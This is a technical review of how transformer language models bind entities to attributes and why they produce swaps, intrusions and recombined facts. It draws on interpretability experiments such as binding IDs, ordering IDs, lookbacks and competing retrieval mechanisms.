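# Attribute Binding Errors and Recombined Facts in Transformer Models

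## What binding is and what counts as a binding error

In the study of neural networks, binding means representing which attribute belongs to which entity when several of each are present. Language models have to do this whenever a text mentions more than one person, object or variable. For example, to answer questions about the prompt "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", a model must represent the two names, the two countries, and which person lives in which country. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses prompts almost exactly like this one in its experiments. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) opens with a more everyday case, a configuration file full of variables and their values.

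Suppose a model gives the wrong answer when asked where Alice lives. A *swap* is a wrong answer that is the attribute of another entity in the same prompt, such as Thailand if the prompt says another person lives there. An *intrusion* is a wrong answer that belongs to no entity in the prompt, such as Peru if the prompt places no one there. A *fabrication* is an intrusion that names nothing real, such as an invented country.

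These labels describe the output, not its cause. An error is a *binding error* only if the model had the entity and the attribute and went wrong because it lost or misused their pairing. Swaps are likely candidates, but a model that had failed to register France at all might also answer Thailand, the only country left to it. Correct answers can also hide a lost pairing, since a model that guessed between the two countries would be right half the time.

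Models seldom answer with a value that was not in the prompt, at least in tasks that ask for recall from a list. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports errors from 54 models and checks each wrong response against every value in the prompt. Values that appeared nowhere in the prompt made up 0.9% of errors when later items interfered with earlier ones, and 0.2% when earlier items interfered with later ones. The remaining errors were not all swaps between entities. In the first condition, about half of all errors were failures to give any value. In the second, the most common error was an older value of the right item, which involves no second entity. In that paper, "intrusion" means a value that was in the prompt, while in this report it means one that was not.

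The same distinction appears in work on images. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) separates reporting an object that is absent from the picture from giving a real object the wrong attribute. A model can report absent objects while giving every real object the right attributes, so we learn little about binding by testing whether it reports absent objects.

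### The binding problem

A list of the features in a scene does not say which of them go together. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, illustrate this with two images, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. Both contain red, blue, a square and a circle. If a network gave each feature its own vector and represented a scene by adding the vectors up, the two images would come out identical:

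red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

No later stage of the network could tell them apart, because the difference between them is lost in the sum. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call this the "superposition catastrophe", a term they take from the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg. They trace a simple form of the problem in neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) explains that the brain has the same problem, since separate populations of neurons in the visual cortex respond to colour, orientation and motion, and their activity alone does not determine which features belong to the same object. People sometimes report an object that combines features of two different objects, which psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

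A network can avoid this ambiguity by using a separate code for every combination, so that the codes for "red square" and "red circle" have nothing in common. Twenty colours and twenty shapes then need 400 codes, instead of the 40 needed to represent colours and shapes separately. Also, nothing the network learns about red squares carries over to red circles. The scheme is unworkable for names and countries, since a prompt can pair any name with any place.

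The input itself is rarely ambiguous. Word order shows that Alice goes with France, and position in the picture shows which shape is red. The network has to keep that information in a form it can use later. Greff and his co-authors argued in 2020 that existing networks could not bind flexibly, and that this was the underlying reason they failed to generalise as people do. That claim now looks too strong for text. On prompts with two people, Feng and Steinhardt measured accuracies of 0.99 and 1.00 in LLaMA-30b, a model released in 2023 and long since surpassed. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have done worse. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* describes a noticeable drop in performance when scenes are cluttered or objects share features. So transformers can bind, but why they sometimes fail still needs explaining.

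### Prompt, image and weights

A trained model's weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input.

In-context binding, the binding of pairs stated in the prompt, must happen in the activations, as Feng and Steinhardt point out. One prompt may put Alice in France and the next may put her in Thailand, and the same weights have to produce the right answer both times. Experimenters can make sure that the weights don't already contain the answer by randomizing the pairs. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) drew eight nouns and eight action words at random for every trial and paired them off, so that a noun on its own gave no clue to its partner. The same applies to images, where a square may be red in one picture and blue in the next, so the weights cannot hold the answer in advance.

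A *stored fact* is an association that training left in the model's weights. A model can use it to say that Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw with no help from the prompt. Recall of a stored fact can go wrong in a way that looks much like a swap. A *recombined fact* is a false statement that joins real parts of two or more true facts learned in training, such as "Marie Curie's birthplace was Paris." Paris was Pierre Curie's birthplace and also the city where Marie Curie worked, so the wording doesn't show whether the error came from a fact about her husband or another fact about her. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) draws this distinction among the errors of small trained models, separating answers that give the right type of attribute but for a nearby subject from answers that give another attribute of the right subject.

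Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that models amalgamate facts into such statements even when every statement in the training data is true. The meaning of "amalgamated hallucination" has since shifted. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for wrongly merging facts or conditions within a single prompt, which is a failure in the model's activations.

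Whether "binding" is the right word for stored facts is open to dispute. Wang and Sun (2025) argue that it is in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They distinguish perceptual binding, which combines raw input into a coherent concept, from conceptual binding, which forms unified long-term knowledge. Their main evidence is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often cannot say who Mary Stone's husband is. They conjecture that the model fails to connect Mary Stone as an answer with Mary Stone as a subject, and that training also mixes up what the model stores about people with similar names. Such mixing could plausibly produce recombined facts. The reversal curse itself is weaker evidence of recombination, because a model can fail to retrieve a fact without producing a false combination.

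### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Vision-language models do something similar with small patches of an image. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the *residual stream* and described it as a communication channel between layers. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector x at a position:

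x′ = x + attention(x and earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector q at the current position i and a key vector k at every position j up to and including it. The match between query and key sets how much the head takes from position j:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

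Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. If the question is about Alice, some head has to put more weight on the position of "France" than on that of "Thailand". When the two keys get similar scores, the mix will contain information from both positions.

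Language models of this kind attend only to the current word and earlier ones. In "Alice lives in France", a head can therefore collect information about Alice at the word "France", but not about France at the word "Alice". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows that this matters for binding, because the model needs a different way to answer "Who lives in France?" than "Where does Alice live?"

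The MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers) process each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often compare them to a key-value memory. One weight matrix detects patterns in the residual stream and another adds content associated with them. This makes MLP layers a natural place to look for stored facts.

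At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In a swap, Thailand's logit is higher than France's, and the printed answer is the same whether the margin is large or tiny.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Ravulapalli and colleagues ran 600 trials per model and seed, recorded the residual stream at the end of each question, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the correct action word from it. They used 200 trials to fit the probe, 200 to choose the best layer, and 200 to test it, because choosing among dozens of layers on the test trials would inflate the score. They also kept the list of pairs fixed while changing which noun the question named,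 so a probe that detected only which words were present could not predict how the correct answer changed.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Ravulapalli and colleagues say this of their own probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same caution about conclusions drawn from the presence of information in a network.

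An *intervention* goes further. It replaces or edits activations and records how the output changes. Feng and Steinhardt's basic experiment, transposed to the example, goes like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and keep its activations.
2. Run it on another prompt, say Carol in Peru and Dave in Japan.
3. Copy the activations at "Peru" over those at "France", and leave everything else in the first run as it was.
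4. Ask where Alice lives, and where Bob lives.

The model now places Alice in Peru and still places Bob in Thailand. The copied activations evidently encoded the country. They did not tie it to Carol, or the model would not have placed Alice in Peru. Feng and Steinhardt hold the prompt's other activations fixed so that the change cannot affect how the model represents Bob.

Researchers can also edit a vector instead of replacing it with a copy of another. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test that subtracts the average vector for "the question is about the first pair" and adds the average for "the question is about the second pair". If the model then gives the other entity's attribute, the result counts as a flip, meaning that the edit has caused a swap.

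The procedure must be changed for stored facts, because no second prompt holds the fact. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues did this in 2022. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle" until the probability of the answer "Seattle" fell sharply. Then they restored clean activations one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. The MLP layers at the subject's name mattered early on, and attention at the last token mattered later.

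Interventions are the stronger evidence, but Feng and Steinhardt ran theirs on prompts that the model already handled almost perfectly. Their results show how the model binds attributes correctly, which does not necessarily explain its binding errors.

### One fault or several

Explanations of binding errors differ. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks an entity and its attribute with the same abstract tag, a binding ID, which would lead to errors when two tags are hard to tell apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that models combine several retrieval signals, and that the signal based on list position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists. In vision-language models, *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces errors to interference between objects that share a feature. Ravulapalli and Chadha measure how recall declines as the number of pairs grows, which establishes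 a limit but not its cause. Other evidence suggests that a model can retain the correct pairing without using it. *Legible Failures* and *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) both report probes that recover correct answers on trials where the model gave a wrong one. For recombined facts, the leading explanations are that frequent facts displace rarer ones and that stored representations overlap.

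Some of these could be true together. Similar tags might be one form of interference, and a heavier load might make any of the other faults more likely. But a displaced stored fact and a confused pair in a prompt may have nothing in common except a false answer made of true pieces.

Existing classifications of false outputs do not separate binding errors from other errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulation, which fills a gap in knowledge, from "semantic illusion", a wrong answer to a question that the same model can answer correctly on another occasion or in other words. Many binding errors would count as semantic illusions, but so would many errors that involve no second entity.

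Whether false answers made of true pieces all come from one kind of fault affects how they can be fixed. If the model never formed the pairing, someone has to supply the information again. If it formed the pairing but did not use it, Ravulapalli and colleagues argue that the error may be detectable and repairable while the model is running. Neither remedy obviously helps with a fact that was stored badly during training.

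## The view that models bind with abstract tags

Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models give an entity and its attribute the same abstract tag, called a binding ID, much as a cloakroom gives a coat and its owner the same number. In this view, the tag is unrelated to the content of the entity or the attribute, and the model needs only the tag to match them.

For the prompt about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the mechanism has four steps:

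1. The model assigns each pair a tag that does not depend on the words in the pair. Call these tags 0 and 1.
2. The activations at "Alice" encode the name and tag 0, and those at "Bob" encode the name and tag 1.
3. The activations at "France" encode the country and tag 0, and those at "Thailand" encode the country and tag 1.
4. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same tag as Alice.

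On this view, the activations at "France" do not represent Alice herself. A transformer could more simply write Alice's name into the vector at "France" and search for it when the question comes. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*, and most of their experiments should give different results depending on which scheme the model uses.

### Moving activations around

If the model uses tags, an experimenter should be able to replace one member of a pair without disturbing the pairing. Feng and Steinhardt call this *factorizability*. The experiment that placed Alice in Peru is one test of it. In another, they replaced both members of a pair, which amounts to copying "Carol" over "Alice" and "Peru" over "France". The model then placed Carol in Peru. When they asked about Alice, it spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers.

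Feng and Steinhardt also predicted *position independence*. If the model matches tags, the position of the tagged activations in the prompt should not matter. This is easy to test in the LLaMA and Pythia models, because they add information about position inside each attention layer and not to the residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt could therefore change the apparent position of an activation without changing its content. They gradually shifted the positions of the two people's activations until the two had swapped places. A model that paired people and countries by position would have reversed its answers, but the answers hardly changed.

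Doing the same with the countries had a small effect. A country at a later position got a higher probability, whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it in their accuracy measure by subtracting each answer's median log-probability before comparing the answers. The correction makes sense for finding where the model stores the pairing. But users get the uncorrected answer, and a bias towards later items could cause a swap even if the model's tags are correct.

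### Exchanging the tags

Feng and Steinhardt next tested whether the model attaches a tag by simple addition. For pair number k, with entity e and attribute a, their hypothesis is:

activation at the entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) are vectors for the entity and the attribute, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the entity's and the attribute's vectors for tag k. The two tag vectors can differ, as long as the model treats them as a match.

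No one can read the tag vectors directly, but subtraction gives the difference between them. If "France" is in the first pair of one prompt and the second pair of another, the part that represents France cancels out:

Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference, and the matching one for entities, by averaging over 500 samples. They then added Δ_A to the activations at the first attribute and subtracted it from those at the second. This exchanges the two tags and leaves the countries where they were. The results for LLaMA-30B were:

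| Tags exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attributes only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Entities only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The recovery in the last row is the strongest evidence here. Damaging the activations could lower accuracy, but damaging them a second time would not restore it. When Feng and Steinhardt used random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above in every condition.

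The accuracy measure compares only the answers that belong to the people in the prompt. With two people, an accuracy of zero therefore means that the model ranked the other person's answer higher every time. The experimenters could reliably produce swaps by changing only the tags.

The model also used the edited pairing in later reasoning. The actual prompts say that a person lives in the capital city of France, so the model has to answer "Paris". In a harder version, LLaMA-65B had to work out the city and then look up the favourite colour of the person living there. Its accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 0.73 to about 0.25 when either set of tags was swapped, and returned to 0.71 when both were. Swapping tags also worked on prompts that link a name, a country and a hobby.

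If tags are abstract, tags from one kind of prompt should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt took prompts with three people and replaced the differences between the tags with differences they had measured on other tasks. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| People listed first, then countries, with "respectively" | 0.87 |
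| People and foods | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Zero vector | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The "respectively" prompts list all the people before any of the countries, so a tag cannot just mark words that stand close together. The lower figures for other tasks suggest that tasks share much, but not all, of the tag code. The biographies are a special case because each is many tokens long, while the method assumes that an attribute occupies a single token.

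### What happens when two tags are close together

Feng and Steinhardt's experiments on the geometry of tags have the clearest implications for errors. They measured tag differences in the smaller LLaMA-13B, using prompts with three pairs. This gave two directions, which define a plane of possible tags. They then took prompts with two pairs, erased the difference between the tags, and assigned new tags from various points on the plane.

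When the two points were far apart, the model answered accurately, even if the points were well away from any tag the model had produced itself. When the points were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. Tags therefore seem to lie in a continuous space, where distance determines how well the model can tell them apart.

The attention formula suggests why. Suppose that a head answers the question about Alice by comparing a query that carries her tag with the keys at the two countries. The softmax then gives:

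weight on France / weight on Thailand = exp(q · (k_France − k_Thailand) / √d)

If the two keys differ mainly in their tags, they become more similar as the tags do. The ratio approaches one, and the head passes on France and Thailand almost equally. A small bias, such as the one towards later items, could then determine the answer. Feng and Steinhardt only speculated that attention heads compare tags in this way, but later work on individual heads partly supports the idea.

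On the tag view, a binding error could happen when the model represents both people and both countries but cannot tell their tags apart, so it gives the wrong country. The error would be a swap rather than an intrusion, because only attributes that carry a tag are candidates.

However, Feng and Steinhardt induced the model's confusion by intervening on it. Their experiment shows that close tags are enough to cause errors, but it doesn't show that tags are close together when a model makes errors without intervention.

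### Tags as places in an order

Feng and Steinhardt left open what a tag represents. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that it represents an item's place in the order of mention, which they call an *ordering ID*. Their prompts listed seven pairs, such as objects and the lettered boxes that held them. They collected the activations at each box's letter and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes appeared in the prompt.

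They then moved an activation along that direction. One prompt listed coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, each in its own box, and ended by naming the box with the coffee. One step along the direction changed the answer to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps should have produced "coat" but gave "map" again. Four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues say the irregularity arises because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed-size step may stay within one range or jump over the next. They found similar patterns in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

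This is compatible with position independence because an item's place in the order of mention is different from its token position. The model appears to set the tag from the order of mention, after which the tag stays with the activation wherever an experimenter moves it. Dai and colleagues tried to separate order from token position by adding filler words and dummy sentences, which change an item's token position but not its place in the order.

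If tags are places in an order, some should be easier to confuse than others. Neighbours in the list have neighbouring tags, so a slightly inaccurate tag should lead to the attribute of an adjacent entity more often than to that of a distant one. The similar tags account can make this prediction only if something determines which tags are similar, and on this view the order of mention determines it.

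A single number is not enough when each entity has several attributes. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that give, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction for the entity's number and the other for the relation's number. If Sean appears before Jose, and birthplaces appear before homes, Jose's home is in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2.

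Moving activations along the grid raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell and lowered the score of the original answer. Disturbing the grid reduced accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect. The grid also allows for a type of error that cannot appear in the two-person prompts. If the model got the relation's number wrong, it would give Jose's birthplace when asked about his home. This would be a binding error but not a swap, because it involves no other entity.

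The 2026 results also indicate that tags are not fully abstract. When two relations had similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", their attributes lay close together in the grid. The relation's number therefore partly reflects meaning as well as order, and models may confuse similar relations more easily.

Transfer between contexts was also less direct than the early results suggested. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes Feng and Steinhardt's finding as a low-dimensional subspace that transfers across tasks. But Dai and colleagues found in 2026 that a grid fitted to one subject area often predicted the numbers poorly in another. Predictions improved once they shifted the activations by the average difference between the two areas, so the layout seems to stay much the same while its location in activation space changes.

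### From the tag to the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the retrieval step through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, such as Bob filling a bottle with beer and then Carla filling a cup with coffee. The model has to bind a character, a container and a drink to answer questions about what a character believes a container holds.

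The researchers describe a recurring pattern that they call a *lookback*. The model copies one piece of information, such as an ordering ID, to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits next to a *payload*, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the position where the model has to use the payload. The pointer produces a query that matches the address's key, so attention brings the payload forward to that position.

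Answering a question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

1. In the *binding lookback*, the question supplies pointers for Carla and the cup. These match an address at the word "coffee", where the model has stored the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup. The payload is the ordering ID of the coffee, which amounts to "second drink".
2. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes the pointer, and the payload is the word "coffee".

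The evidence for the separate steps comes from an intervention at the final position, just before the answer. Prakash and colleagues used two stories, one with the answer "coffee" and one with the answer "tea". The tea story had different drinks and introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order. When they copied activations from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did so at layers between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was not the correct answer to either story.

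A pointer explains this odd result. In the middle layers, the copied activations contained something like "first drink" and did not yet contain "tea". The first drink in the coffee story was beer. Here too, the experimenters caused a swap without changing the words for any of the people, containers or drinks.

An error could occur in either of the two lookbacks. The binding lookback could return the wrong ordering ID, or the answer lookback could fetch the wrong word for the right ID. Both failures would usually produce a swap, so a researcher could not tell from the answer alone which lookback had failed.

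### Pairings that change midway

In real texts, pairings often change, as when people move house or programs assign new values to variables. A model could rewrite its record of every pairing after each change, or keep the original record and work out the effect of the changes when it is asked a question.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used prompts that put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then state that the contents of R and S are swapped, and ask what Box R contains. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from its original mention, while information about the boxes passed through the sentence describing the swap. Copying activations at the end of that sentence affected the answer less than copying them at the final position, where the model retrieves the answer. So the model seems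 to leave the sock's tag unchanged and redirect the question from Box R's tag to Box S's.

With only 38 of its 672 attention heads active, Gemma2-9B reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random groups of 38 heads. Among these 38 heads, Oh and Demberg identified some that select which earlier position to read from, and they applied the logic of Feng and Steinhardt's exchange inside those heads. If the heads match a tag in the query with a tag in the key, changing either tag should direct attention to the other box's pair, and changing both should leave attention unchanged.

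The table gives the change in the logarithm of the attention ratio. A positive number means that attention moved towards the other pair.

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma2-9B fits the prediction of two matching tags well, although changing the query switched the pair with the most attention in only 47% of cases. Gemma3-12B shows the same pattern much more weakly. The Llama models do not fit the prediction. Changing the keys moved their attention, but changing the query did little and did not cancel the effect of changing the keys. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. However, their method assumes that a tag is a fixed direction, so it may instead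 be missing part of how Llama represents the query.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, also found that models don't work out where objects are until the question is asked. Their prompts described seven boxes and gave instructions to add, remove or move objects. At the last token before the answer, probes on CodeLlama-13B could predict with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box named in the question. Probes for where every object was stayed below 30% accuracy, counting only objects that the prompt had mentioned. When an instruction added an object to a box, the model used the same subspace for order as for the opening description.

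The model handled removal differently, putting a "remove" tag on the object without specifying a box. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the object's name, the model listed the object again, but erasing the corresponding signal at the box's number did not have this effect. This shortcut causes no errors in the standard test, because each object appears in only one box. They therefore wrote new prompts in which it should cause errors, and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object.

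| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, which the text removes from one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object from a box that does not hold it | 84% | 49% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

This is better evidence about ordinary errors than the experiments with exchanged tags, because the researchers predicted from the model's internals where it would fail and then found those failures in unedited runs. Erasing the remove tag also restored the missing object in 73% to 74% of the failures with two matching objects. Erasing the tag helped less with objects that the text had put back, probably because the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

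The prompts with two matching objects show the clearest binding error. The model tracks the object, the boxes and the removal, but not which box the removal applies to. This error is an omission rather than a swap. The prompts that remove an object from the wrong box are harder to interpret, since a human reader might also assume the instruction is a mistake and remove the object from the box that contains it.

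### Why training produces tags

The transformer architecture doesn't require a model to use tags. To find out where tags come from, Melody Zixuan Li and Taylor Webb trained small networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* In one task, a minimal version of binding, the input has two entity-attribute pairs and then repeats one of the entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the network has to output "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and the pairings were new each time.

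Li and Webb report a flip rate, the share of prompts in which exchanging the two pairs' average vectors caused a swap. A high flip rate means the network represents which pair the question is about in a form that does not depend on the words.

The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies. Li and Webb also varied the share of tokens that appeared in training only as entities or only as attributes. The flip rate fell from 100% when every token could play either role to 44% when every token had a fixed role.

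A standard transformer and a network built only from MLP layers, with no attention, both reached a flip rate of 100%. The transformer learned faster, though, on a related task in which networks had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. It reached its highest accuracy after about 20,000 training steps, while the MLP network took about 40,000.

A plausible reason is that varied data makes shortcuts useless. A network can learn something about each word when there are only a few, but when it is trained on thousands in every combination, it does better with a rule that doesn't depend on the particular words. The pattern task supports this. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, transformers reached 95% accuracy while their flip rate was still only about 5%, and the flip rate rose only after much more training. So a model can answer correctly for a long time without an abstract mechanism.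 Networks trained with a small vocabulary and fixed roles also did well on familiar prompts but failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. A model that relied on such shortcuts would make mistakes unrelated to close tags.

It is hard to say how far Li and Webb's results apply to large language models. Their transformer was the size of GPT-2 Small, and the binding task never had more than two pairs. Ordinary text has a huge vocabulary, which should encourage models to use tags, but it also uses names mostly as entities and countries mostly as attributes, which should discourage this.

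The flip test is also weaker than Feng and Steinhardt's exchange because it edits only the position of the question, so it cannot show by itself that the entity and its attribute carry matching tags. As further evidence for the transformer, Li and Webb found that two heads in its first layer carried the number of the pair and heads in later layers fetched the attribute. They leave open how the MLP network does it.

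### Exceptions and limits

Feng and Steinhardt themselves found a case that tags do not explain. They asked a model to classify film reviews, listing lettered options before each review, such as C for negative and A for positive. LLaMA-30B could not do the task in this format, so they used tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They then swapped the letters in a second prompt and copied activations from the ends of its option lines into the first prompt.

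The copied positions held the same text in both prompts (the last part of the word "Negative" and the space after it), and the options came in the same order. If the model used tags, the copied activations should have had the same content as the ones they replaced, so the answers should not have changed. Instead, the model switched almost completely to the second prompt's letters. The activations at the option must therefore have contained the letter itself, which is direct binding.

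This exception comes from one unusual format and one model, so it does little to undermine the results on other tasks. But before treating a binding error in an arbitrary prompt as an error with tags, a researcher would have to establish that the model was using tags for that prompt.

A broader objection is that the original experiments used artificial prompts with two or three pairs. Later work has partly answered this. The ordering ID experiments used seven pairs. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) looked for a subspace in which a name is similar to the occupation bound to it, but not to other people's occupations. Their probes, trained on simple template sentences, still worked when the same content appeared as a short story or in Spanish.

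The 2026 grid experiments used texts of several sentences, including paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, and the grid appeared in 13 arrangements of entities and relations. All of those texts were machine-generated, however. In a collection of real documents, Dai and colleagues could identify the signal only in passages that resembled the examples they had used to find it. Evidence that models use tags when processing ordinary human writing is therefore still limited.

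The age of the original LLaMA models is a weaker objection. Feng and Steinhardt found that exchanging tags worked more reliably in larger models, and Prakash and colleagues also tested their account on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But interventions require access to a model's activations, and all of these models have public weights, so whether the most capable closed models bind in the same way is still unknown.

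Long lists of pairs are a more serious problem for the tag view. If a tag is a position in an order, it works only if the model can tell neighbouring positions apart, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional signal becomes diffuse in the middle of long lists.

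## The view that several retrieval signals compete

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models make up for the blurred positional signal in long lists by using two other signals. One uses the item named in the question, and the other points directly to the answer. If they are right, a model could make a binding error because one signal is weak or because the signals point to different items.

### Three ways to find an answer

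Suppose a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. The model could find the answer in three ways:

- With the *positional mechanism*, it works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the food or drink from the fourth group. The group's number does the same job as an ordering ID in the tag view.
- With the *lexical mechanism*, it searches for the group that contains "Tim" and retrieves the food or drink from there.
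- With the *reflexive mechanism*, it follows a pointer that leads straight to "tea".

The reflexive mechanism seems roundabout because the model must already have found the pointer somewhere, but it makes more sense for the reverse question, "Who loves tea?" Attention only looks backwards, so the model can store a copy of "Tim" at "tea" but can't store a copy of "tea" at "Tim". A later search for "Tim" therefore leads to "tea", but a search for "tea" doesn't lead directly to "Tim". Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model looks back at the earlier "tea", collects the pointer and follows it to "Tim".

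Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention in prompts that put objects in lettered boxes. Answering what is in Box Q requires the pointer because the object comes before the letter. When they stopped the "Q" in the question from attending to the "Q" in the list and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6%. For the question of which box holds the ball, which does not require the pointer, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention in every layer from the question's "ball" to all the listed items.

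### Prompts that separate the mechanisms

In an ordinary run all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the output can't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore built pairs of prompts like this one:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
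| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the second prompt and copied the residual stream at its last token into the first run. They did this at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, when the vector holds the information needed to find the answer but not the answer itself. The model then finishes the first prompt with the second prompt's search information, and its answer reveals which part of that information it used:

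- "jam" if it used the position, because the second question is about group 2
- "ale" if it used the name, because the first prompt says that Ann loves ale
- "pie" if it used the pointer, because the second prompt's answer is "pie"
- "tea" if the copied vector had no effect

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied vector might already contain the word "pie" and not just a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod", as we would expect if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the vector one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it was able to output a word missing from the prompt.

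### Lists of twenty groups

The main experiments tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two of the smaller ones did all ten, which ranged from musicians and their instruments to Python dictionaries.

When the copied vector pointed to a group at the start or end of the list, the model's answer followed that position. For groups in the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of answers. The model otherwise relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for the first item in a group, mostly on the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last item, and on both when it asked for a middle item.

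Many other answers matched none of the three predictions. These came mostly from groups near the one that the position indicated, and became rarer with distance from it. In the middle of a list, then, the positional signal indicates a set of neighbouring groups rather than a single one.

Adding groups to a list also lengthens the text, so either could cause the blur. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists. The number of groups therefore matters more than text length here. Probes showed a similar pattern, easily separating the first and last groups but confusing the middle ones, especially in longer lists.

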